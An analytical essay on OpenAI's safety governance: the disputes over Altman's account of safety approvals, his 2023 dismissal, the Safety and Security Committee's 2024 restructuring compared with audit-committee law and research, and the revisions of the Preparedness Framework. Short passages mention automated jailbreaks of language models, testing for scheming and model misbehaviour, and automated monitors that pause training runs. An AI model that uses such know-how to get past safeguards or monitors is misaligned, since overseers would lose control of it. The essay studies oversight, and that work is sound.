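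Two other disputes ended in a similar way. *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz's post on the *New Yorker* article, quotes its account of OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher, found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other organisations. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this, and Amodei's recollections deserve some caution because he now runs a rival company, Anthropic. In 2024, after newspapers revealed Altman's plan for a huge chip-making venture, he insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. Leike's objection is more relevant to safety approvals, since it again concerned an approval that Altman implied but the people responsible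 had not given.

People who check claims about safety approvals also need protection, and by Hagey's account Murati and Toner had little. When Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her criticism with the directors. That would have closed one of the few ways directors could learn about the company from someone other than Altman. Hagey also reported that Altman told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board over an article Toner had written, though McCauley had not said so. If Toner had left, the board would have lost the member who had asked for the documents.

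### Altman's dismissal and return

The board voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI announced the decision the next day. The board said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

The safety approvals were one of several reasons for the decision. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than on any one event, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Sutskever had written the board a memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying", and by then he had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His doubts therefore began around the time of the December meeting. His evidence included the disagreement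 between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey's account of the directors' reasons also includes Altman's personal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, and his conflicting promises to two senior researchers about who would direct the company's research. Mowshowitz considers the false statement about McCauley the gravest item and sufficient on its own.

The timing also suggests that the December discrepancy was not decisive, since the directors kept Altman for eleven months after Toner found it. They acted when Sutskever and Murati brought them evidence from inside the company, including screenshots of messages. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board that cannot trust its CEO cannot oversee safety, or much else, because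 it has to verify everything itself and usually lacks the time and staff to do so.

The directors felt unable to disclose that much of their evidence came from Murati, because doing so would expose her. They didn't even tell Murati why they had dismissed Altman, although they had just made her interim chief executive. She and other executives then threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within thirty minutes. The directors could have published the discrepancy that Toner had found in December 2022 without revealing Murati as a source, since Toner had requested the documents herself. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were saying by telephone that the board had staged "an evil coup", and the discrepancy would have given employees one concrete fact about safety reviews to weigh against that account.

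*OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had formal authority to dismiss him and had used it correctly, but they could not make the decision last once the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Any later board committee had to work with a chief executive who had returned after being dismissed, the strongest action the board could take.

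### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which were based on more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. WilmerHale concluded that the earlier board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm also criticised them for acting hastily and not giving him a chance to respond.

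Toner's testimony is compatible with this, since she too described a problem of honesty rather than a dispute about a dangerous product. But trust and safety are less distinct than the summary suggests, because some of the statements that had damaged trust were about safety reviews. A director who believes GPT-4 Turbo is harmless can still conclude that she cannot oversee the next model if she can't rely on what the chief executive tells her about its approval.

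Outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale treated those statements, because the firm produced no written report for publication. *The New Yorker* found that it had delivered its findings in oral briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might lead to another one. Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake", which seems too strong for an inquiry on that scale, but OpenAI has given outsiders no way to show that he is wrong. A written report could have recorded whether the lawyers had compared Altman's claims of December 2022 with the joint board's files, which would have been one of the simplest tasks in the investigation.

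### The verdict and the witnesses

The trial produced sworn testimony about the approvals but no ruling on them. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. In May 2026, a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The judge had said before the trial that the case was partly about whether jurors would find the witnesses credible. But because the jury decided the case on the deadline, it did not have to say whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors.

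Every important witness had something at stake. Musk was suing a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, and had once wanted control of OpenAI's for-profit business, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounted. His lawyers chose which parts of the depositions to play, so jurors probably heard the passages worst for Altman. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. If Musk won, Altman stood to lose his position at a company valued at $852 billion that was preparing to go public.

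Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the struggle with Altman, so each had a reason to show that firing him was justified. Toner knows of the December 2022 discrepancy firsthand because she requested the documents. McCauley knows firsthand what the employee told her after the meeting, but her account of GPT-4 Turbo presumably came from Sutskever or Murati.

Murati is harder to dismiss as partisan. She now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, but she wanted Altman to stay in 2023 and helped to bring him back. She still defended that choice in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him. She told the court that her criticism of him was "completely management related", according to a report by *The Verge* that techyes reposted. Toner criticised Murati's part in the crisis, describing her as watching which way the wind blew without realising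 that she was the wind. This criticism concerns Murati's courage in November 2023 and gives no reason to doubt her account of the conversation with Kwon.

The strongest evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is Kwon's Slack reply from 2023, which does not depend on anyone's memory. He wrote it before Musk sued and before Murati had a company of her own, and he has stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI played down the exchange but did not deny it. The evidence about December 2022 is weaker because it rests mainly on Toner's account of documents that the public has not seen. OpenAI and Microsoft could settle that question by releasing the joint board's list of approvals from that month.

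## The Safety and Security Committee before and after Altman left it in 2024

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman returned to the company. He was one of its first members, although the committee was supposed to advise the board on the safety of what he and his staff were building. In September, he and every other OpenAI employee left the committee, and the board gave it more power.

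### The departures of May 2024

Two weeks before OpenAI formed the committee, both leaders of its superalignment team left the company. The team studied how to keep AI systems under human control once they surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike (SiliconANGLE, 2024). *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike left within hours of Sutskever's departure. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, on the day OpenAI announced the committee.

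The committee was to review OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the superalignment team did research, and there is no account of it having any say over releases. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nonetheless described the committee as a new team with the same task as the superalignment team, which Altman had just dismantled. The committee depended on researchers inside the company to find problems, and OpenAI soon had fewer of them. By August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former researcher whom Goldman (2024) interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI*. OpenAI has not published its own count.

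Former employees could have told the directors a lot, but some had reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. TIME reported that OpenAI said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them.

### The two versions compared

| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI's board | Zico Kolter, head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
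| Other directors | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Paul Nakasone |
| Staff members | Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security), Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist) | None |
| OpenAI employees | 6 of 9 members | 0 of 4 members |
| Task | Evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days and advise on safety and security decisions | Oversee safety and security in the development and release of models |
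| Power over a release | Recommendations to the full board | Authority, "along with the full board", to delay it |
| Sources of information | Its own staff members, and experts whom OpenAI consulted | Briefings from company leadership, regular technical reports, and contact with safety and security staff |
| Role in safety rules | Recommends improvements | Approves a new framework for model launches |

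D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Seligman was Sony's general counsel, and Nakasone is a retired US Army general.

Critics objected to the membership of the committee's first version. IT Brew ran the headline *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024), and SiliconANGLE wrote that the panel consisted entirely of insiders. The descriptions differ because Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman sat on OpenAI's board but did not work for the company. Altman and five people who worked under him held the other six of the nine seats. OpenAI did not announce whether the staff members could vote. If they could, employees had a majority on a committee that reviewed their own work, but if only directors voted, Altman had one of four votes.

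The September change was less abrupt than a comparison of the two announcements suggests, because the committee's balance had already shifted toward outside directors over the summer. Nakasone joined in June and Kolter on 8 August, when Altman and Taylor were still members (OpenAI, 2024). Schulman left the company that month (Fortune, 2024). If nobody replaced him, the committee then had five outside directors and five employees.

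The committee's powers changed more sharply. Morris (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that they had grown from making recommendations to delaying launches. Executives have to persuade a committee that can delay a release, whereas a committee that can only make recommendations has to persuade the directors to act on them.

OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee can delay a model launch by itself. OpenAI wrote that the committee "will, along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay them. This could mean that the committee and the board can each order a delay, or that they must act together, in which case the committee's four members need the agreement of a board that includes Altman. OpenAI did not publish a charter with the announcement that would settle this, or a rule for a tied vote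 among the four members. Its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California dealt with the power to halt releases.

The promise that leadership would brief the committee on "major model releases" has another gap. If executives decide which releases are major, they can keep a model from the committee by calling it minor. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo had raised the same problem for the joint board a year earlier, and the September announcement did not solve it.

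When OpenAI announced the first version of the committee in May, it said it had recently begun training its next frontier model, so the committee had no chance to advise on whether to start. The September version's remit covers development as well as release, but a release is the only step OpenAI said the committee could delay.

### The review of o1

In September OpenAI cited the committee's review of o1, a new series of models that reason at length before they answer, as an example of its work. The committee looked at the safety test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch.

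The old committee almost certainly carried out the o1 review. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that the members had reviewed o1 before publication, and the models were already out when OpenAI announced on 16 September that the committee "will become" independent. Altman was presumably still a member during the review, as were Madry and Weng, whose teams were responsible for testing models and making them safe. Madry and Weng may have been the most useful members, since they could explain what the tests had covered. But they were also helping to judge their own work, and Altman wanted to launch the product he was helping to judge.

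The model that the committee reviewed, o1, had some potential for harm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that OpenAI released o1 after finding that it had "Medium" capabilities in two risk categories, one covering biological and chemical threats and the other persuasion. OpenAI did not disclose how long the committee's members had to read the results, or whether they questioned those ratings, asked for more tests or considered a delay. Without those details, the fact that the committee reviewed o1 does not show how thorough the review was.

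### The five recommendations

The committee's 90 days ended on 26 August. Three weeks later, after the full board had considered the committee's five recommendations, OpenAI published them and said it was adopting them all.

The committee's first proposal was independent governance, which meant changing its own membership. Altman sat on both the committee that proposed removing him and the board that accepted the proposal. Perhaps he agreed that a chief executive should not be on the committee, or perhaps he did not expect to lose much by leaving. Morris thought the aim was to address concerns about conflicts of interest. That is the obvious explanation for removing Altman and the staff, but it doesn't explain why Taylor, who was not an employee, also left. OpenAI gave no reason for his departure.

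The second recommendation concerned security. OpenAI planned to divide up internal access to information more strictly and hire more people for its round-the-clock security team. It was also considering a centre for AI companies to share intelligence about cyberattacks. The third and fourth were to publish more about safety work and to cooperate more with outside organisations. It's hard to tell what the committee added here, because OpenAI mostly listed things it was already doing, such as publishing system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks), working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safe use of AI in laboratories, and collaborating with the American and British AI safety institutes.

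The fifth could matter more than the others. OpenAI promised a single safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. A committee that sets the criteria beforehand can influence every launch, including those it has no time to examine. It can also decide what counts as safe enough before anyone has announced a launch date. If directors first discuss the standard after a model is finished, they already know which standards would delay it and what the delay would cost.

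Approval is weaker than drafting, though. OpenAI's staff would write the framework, and the directors would have to notice what was missing from it.

### What Altman's exit changed

The clearest gain from Altman leaving the committee is that he no longer votes there on his own proposals. Executives, of whom Altman is the most senior, decide whether to release a model after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. When he sat on the committee, he could approve a release as chief executive and then help decide whether the committee should object.

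Altman's absence also changes what employees can tell the committee. A safety researcher who doubts that a model is ready may not want to say so to directors in front of Altman, who controls her job. OpenAI said the committee would have "regular engagement with representatives" of the safety and security teams, which could give it a source of information besides Altman. It would be a better source if the committee chose whom to speak to and met them without their managers, but OpenAI did not announce either arrangement.

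Altman remains on the full board, where he can argue against a delay and, unless he has to recuse himself, vote against it. He and his colleagues still brief the committee. His departure from the committee does not prevent another briefing like the one he gave the directors in December 2022, and the members can catch an error only if they ask for the documents, as Toner did.

The rebuilt committee may know less than the old one, because it lost the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, and the chief scientist. Suppose, in Aghion and Tirole's model, that losing these specialists cut the committee's chance of knowing the facts from 0.6 to 0.4, while the executives' chance stayed at 0.9. The executives' share of decisions would then rise from 36% to 54%, even though the committee had gained formal power.

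That calculation is too generous to the old committee because it assumes the outside directors had access to everything the staff members knew. The staff worked for Altman and might not have volunteered facts that embarrassed him while he was in the room. If they withheld such facts, the directors lost little when the staff left the committee. The best arrangement is probably for technical staff to attend as witnesses but not as members, so the directors can question them and then decide alone. The September announcement allows this but doesn't require it.

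### The critics and the case for directors

Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) noted that OpenAI called the committee independent although it consisted of existing directors. Two of the four, Nakasone and Kolter, had joined the board that summer, when Altman was already on it. The article also reported that former employees had written that they resigned because they no longer believed OpenAI would develop its systems safely and honestly, and that Senator Angus King and four colleagues had urged the company to keep its public promises on safety. New committee rules can do little to reassure people who doubt that OpenAI will follow its rules.

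Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley made a more basic objection in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME). They wanted governments to regulate AI. TIME also reported that OpenAI was raising money at a possible valuation of $150 billion, and that the deal might depend on a change to its corporate structure. Directors in that position are under pressure from investors whether or not the chief executive is on the committee.

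The two former directors had an obvious interest in this argument, since it attributes their defeat to a failure of the system. But unlike most other critics, they had held a director's full legal powers, used them to dismiss Altman, and watched him return within five days.

Still, it makes sense to put directors on a safety committee, because they can demand papers from the chief executive, overrule him and replace him. Klein (2000) explains in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* that under state law a corporation's board manages its business and can delegate its authority to committees. A panel of outside experts has only the powers the company agrees to give it, and the company may be able to withdraw them.

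heise compared the rebuilt committee with the Oversight Board that Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up after public criticism. The comparison is useful mainly for the contrast. Meta's board consists of outsiders, who are freer to criticise the company but cannot dismiss its managers. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft had a similar weakness. A committee of directors at least has the legal means to act, even if its members lack the information or the will.

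So the complaint that every member is an OpenAI director is not very strong by itself. It would be more worrying if members depended on the company for money or business, or could learn about its models only from the people they were supposed to oversee. American law has dealt with both problems in another kind of board committee.

### The powers of an audit committee

An audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, is in a similar position to a safety committee, because managers know more about the accounts than directors do and sometimes benefit from presenting them too favourably. After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 301 sets minimum standards for the audit committees of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator,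 implemented them in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which bars exchanges from listing companies that do not comply.

OpenAI was not a listed company in 2024, and a listing would require it to meet section 301's standards only for its accounts, not for AI safety. The section is still useful as a list of what legislators thought independent directors needed to check a management team.

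| What section 301 requires | What OpenAI announced for the SSC in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Every member is a director | Yes |
| No member takes other fees from the company or is affiliated with it | OpenAI calls the committee independent, without defining the word |
| The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to it | No equivalent; company leadership briefs the committee |
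| A procedure for complaints, including confidential and anonymous ones from employees | None |
| Authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers | None |
| Funding for the auditor and advisers, in an amount the committee decides | None |

The first row counters part of Tech.co's complaint, because Congress required board membership and did not regard it as a threat to independence.

The second row is harder to assess. Under section 301, a member of the audit committee may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company except for work as a director. Altman would fail that test as a salaried chief executive. Whether Kolter would pass depends on facts that OpenAI did not publish. When he joined the board, he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up that could well have AI developers as customers. Such connections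 are hard to avoid if a company wants directors who understand the subject, but a clear rule and a public list of payments would let outsiders judge whether they matter.

The third row shows the largest difference. A company's auditor examines its books, and section 301 makes the auditor answer to the audit committee instead of the managers. The audit committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and the managers. An equivalent for the SSC would be an outside laboratory that tests OpenAI's models, reports directly to the SSC and can be dismissed only by the SSC. In 2024 OpenAI promised to explore more independent testing, but the company would arrange it. Even Rob Joyce and John Carlin, the two former government cybersecurity officials who were to support the first committee, were experts whom OpenAI would "retain and consult".

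Other parts of the Act protect the information that auditors and directors receive. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about all significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud by managers. Section 303 prohibits directors and executives from fraudulently misleading the auditor. A similar safety rule would have required Altman to sign a statement in December 2022 about which features the joint board had approved. He might have checked before signing, and if he hadn't, the directors would have had a written statement to compare with the records.

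The SSC has some powers that section 301 does not mention. It shares the authority to delay a release, it approves the launch framework, and under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework it can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. The power to require reports could make up for part of what is missing, if the members ask for raw test results as well as summaries. OpenAI has not announced any power for the committee to obtain the facts without going through management. Employees can write to its members, as three dismissed safety researchers did openly in 2026 in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. But current employees need a confidential channel more than people who have already lost their jobs.

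### How much independence helps

Researchers have tested whether independent audit committees make companies' accounts more reliable. April Klein of New York University studied this in a 2000 working paper, using 687 observations from S&P 500 companies that held annual meetings between July 1991 and June 1993. She excluded banks and other financial firms.

Klein could not observe manipulation directly, so she estimated it from accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations bring in. Some accruals are normal. A growing company has more unpaid bills from customers, for instance, and one with many factories records more depreciation. Klein calculated the abnormal part as

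abnormal accruals = T/A − [a(1/A) + b(ΔR/A) + c(P/A)],

where T is total accruals, A is the company's assets a year earlier, ΔR is the change in sales, and P is the value of its property, plant and equipment. She estimated a, b and c from companies in the same industry. If a company with assets of $1 billion has accruals of −$20 million when the formula predicts −$50 million, its abnormal accruals are $30 million, or 3% of assets. Klein ignored the sign, because managers sometimes want to make profits look smaller.

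Klein found that companies had larger abnormal accruals when outside directors did not form a majority of the audit committee, but found no further benefit when outsiders held every seat. The published version, *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), reports a somewhat broader link between independence and smaller abnormal accruals, and again finds the largest effects where outsiders were in the minority.

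The result is suggestive but not very robust. In the working paper's simplest tests, the effect of a majority was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Klein moved the threshold from 50% to 40% or 60%. Abnormal accruals are also an imperfect sign of manipulation, since an unusual year can produce them even when the accounts are honest.

These findings favour the September change as a whole. Outside directors held three of nine places in May 2024 and at most half by August, the range where Klein found the most trouble. In September they held all four places. How much Altman's exit contributed to the improvement is less clear. If OpenAI had removed only the staff members, the committee would have had five outside directors and Altman, making it 83% outsiders. Also removing Altman took it from a large majority of outsiders to full independence, a step for which Klein found no benefit.

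Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of research in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Of the sixteen studies of audit committees she collected, ten found that complete independence did not improve either company performance or the quality of the accounts, and another gave inconsistent results. Five found an improvement, but Romano considered three of those unreliable because of flaws in their methods. She argued that Congress should not have made full independence compulsory because it had little evidence for forcing the rule on every company. Her argument leaves open whether a particular company might do well to adopt it.

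Most of these studies share a problem that Romano acknowledges. Well-run companies may both choose independent directors and keep honest accounts, so a link between the two does not prove that one causes the other. *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee* (Seil Kim and Klein, 2017) used a better test. In 1999 the main American stock exchanges began to require fully independent audit committees with at least three members, and many companies had to change theirs. Across the 1,122 companies studied, share prices did not rise on average as the rule moved towards approval, and companies that had to change did no better than those that already complied. The quality of financial reporting did not measurably improve either.

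Altman's departure may still have made a difference. Very few of the people who had to leave audit committees under the 1999 rule were serving chief executives. The exchanges already required a majority of independent members before then, and those who had to leave were often former employees or directors with business ties to the company. In Klein's working paper, the chief executive sat on the audit committee at only about 2% of companies, or roughly 14 of the 687 observations, which is too few to show what difference it makes. She remarked that few chief executives choose this most obvious way of influencing the accounts, partly because it looks bad.

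The committee that sets executives' pay is a closer comparison, because a chief executive who sits on it helps to judge himself. Klein found larger abnormal accruals at companies where the chief executive sat on this committee. She suggested that the board might be too friendly with him, or that he might be manipulating profits to increase his pay. The link was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for the chief executive's shareholding, so it is modest evidence for keeping Altman off a committee that reviews his decisions. The ordinary argument that people should not judge their own proposals is a stronger reason.

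Every company in these studies had an outside auditor, whether or not its audit committee was independent. Full independence may have added little because the auditor was already checking the figures and could warn the directors. The SSC had no equivalent for OpenAI's models in 2024. Its members may therefore need independence more than audit committee members do, since nobody else checks what management tells them. But they are less able to use it, because an independent director who hears only from executives has little basis for disagreeing with them.

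The same research suggests that expertise deserves at least as much attention. Romano cites several studies in which accounts were more reliable when the audit committee included a director with financial training, and this mattered more than complete independence. The equivalent at OpenAI would be a director who understands how AI models fail, as Kolter did. In 2023 his team had developed automated ways to get past the safeguards of large language models, so he knew from his own work how a model could pass a safety test and still be easy to misuse. His appointment in August 2024 attracted less attention than Altman's exit five weeks later, but it may have done more to improve the committee's questions. That September he was still the only machine learning researcher among its four members, and Christiano did not join until 2026.

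## Who decides on a release: staff advisers, executives and the board committee

By the time OpenAI's directors consider a new model, the company's staff have normally tested it and its executives want to release it. OpenAI first set out a written procedure for these earlier stages in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, issued on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's return. It replaced that version in April 2025 and promised in August 2026 to change the rules again. In both versions, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. They differ mainly in how much other people learn about a model, and when.

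### The December 2023 draft

The draft assigned a Preparedness team to test models before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. The team would rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. Each model would get one rating without its protections and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with protections was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

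Every month the team was to report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the executives and the board. The SAG would assess each case, and its chair would send the case and proposed next steps to the executives, with a copy to the board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decision. OpenAI promised that directors would receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". A year earlier, Toner had found the error in Altman's account of the joint board's approvals only because she asked for documents.

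The executives were to appoint the SAG's members and chair after consulting the board. Independent auditors would check the evaluations, and the SAG would call for a safety drill at least once a year. The draft also let the Preparedness team ask the SAG to handle its report urgently if a severe risk developed quickly, but this fast track did not give anyone a quicker way to release a model.

OpenAI added two worked examples. In one, a newly trained model turns out to be highly persuasive. In the other, the team finds a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that its successor will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. In both examples, the SAG accepts the evidence, the executives agree with the SAG, and the board does not overrule them. Neither example covers executives rejecting the SAG's advice, which is when it matters most who has the final say.

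### The April 2025 version

The current version of the framework sets out the technical steps more clearly. Staff run automated tests on every model it covers and send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a trial in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that those protections work. The SAG can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release.

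The SAG gained one useful power, which is to make "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. In 2023 Murati had to check with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, after Altman told her that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. Under the newer rule, the SAG should answer that kind of question if someone brings it the case.

The 2025 text no longer promises directors monthly reports or unrequested documents, and it drops the board's consultation on SAG appointments. Instead, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will be given visibility into processes" and can require reports, though it must first know that there is something to ask about. The practical loss may be small, because OpenAI promised in September 2024 to brief the committee on major releases and send it regular technical reports, and the 2025 text does not withdraw that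 promise.

OpenAI also weakened outside checks by replacing the planned audits with third-party testing, which it will arrange if it decides a release needs it and testing is "available and feasible". It gave safety drills a lower priority as well, preferring to continually try to break its own safeguards.

The standard for release also changed. In 2023, staff were to rerun the danger tests on the model with its protections in place and see whether its rating fell to medium. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, rightly, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still comply when a user words the request more cleverly. Protections must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This standard makes more technical sense but depends more on judgement, and the executives can accept whatever risk remains.

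*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary comparing the two versions, praises the new one's structure but notes that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* distinguishes what the policy requires from what it only encourages or allows, and reaches a harsher conclusion. That conclusion is right about the legal freedom the document gives executives, but it doesn't show that they ignore the SAG in practice. A chief executive who released a model against written advice would risk personal consequences if something went wrong.

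The procedure for changing the framework may matter more than any of these details. In 2024 OpenAI promised a single safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2025 text, proposed changes follow the standard process, in which the SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, the executives decide, and the board may reverse the decision. The SSC may still have approved the 2025 version, or OpenAI may have meant a different document in 2024. But if the 2025 text states the whole rule, the executives can change the criteria they have to meet unless the board reverses them.

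### Rival models and internal use

Unlike the draft, the 2025 version has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

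There is a reasonable argument for the clause, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model refuses least. A strict rule at OpenAI may therefore prevent little harm once a careless competitor has released an equally capable model. But the clause doesn't specify how much more protective than its rival OpenAI must remain. If OpenAI's protections blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could go down to 65% and still be more protective. The only obstacle would be the executives' judgement about overall risk, made with advice from the SAG. The SAG must also consider rivals' models in its ordinary assessments, so competition can affect its advice even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

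OpenAI's rules for models that only its own employees use are patchier. In the 2023 draft, "deployment" meant releasing a technology for "external impact", so the limit on deployment did not apply to internal use. The 2025 version does cover internal AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if they are a substantial advance in capability. The safeguards it requires depend on the danger:

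| High capability in | What OpenAI requires for internal use |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security controls, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security controls; protection against misuse only before external release |
| Improving AI itself | Security controls |

The last row is odd, because a model that speeds up AI research would do so mainly inside the company that owns it. OpenAI also left "large-scale" undefined. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), another developer said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after employees were already using the model widely. A third had completed external tests before broad internal use for only some dangers, including cyberattacks and scheming.

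### What OpenAI has published since

In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. For decisions about releases, it mostly refers back to the 2025 procedure. It adds that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that the company will record its reasons. It does not name the person who gives this approval. The SSC receives material updates to the document "for oversight", a weaker term than approval, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for European purposes.

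It has also become less certain who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The 2023 draft gave the team many duties, so abolishing it would have required changing the rules. The 2025 version doesn't mention the team, so OpenAI could reorganise its testers without amending it.

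OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August 2026, promised new rules after the company found that it could not rule out the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. One rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Automated monitors watch training runs and tests in which capable models use tools, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

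Doubt is therefore enough to stop the work, and no executive has to agree first. This power is stronger than any the SAG has over a release, but it applies to incidents during the work, not to release decisions. OpenAI did not specify who can restart a paused activity.

On 1 September OpenAI was still using the 2025 standard, judging in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that the model has to pass tests of its behaviour before employees can use it. This fills part of the gap in the 2025 rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training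 that rewards a model for good results. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 decision procedure by early December 2026.

| | December 2023 draft | April 2025 version | Published in 2026 |
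|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Preparedness team | OpenAI staff, with no team named | Adds a blocking evaluation before internal use, and automated monitors |
| What the SAG may do | Assess cases and propose next steps | Recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | No announced change |
| Who appoints the SAG | Executives, after consulting the board | Executives | No announced change |
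| Who decides on release | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | No announced change |
| What directors see | Monthly reports, and documents without asking | "Visibility into processes", and reports the SSC requires | Adds material updates to the legal framework |
| Must directors approve a release? | No, but the board may reverse a decision | No, but the board may reverse a decision | No announced change |
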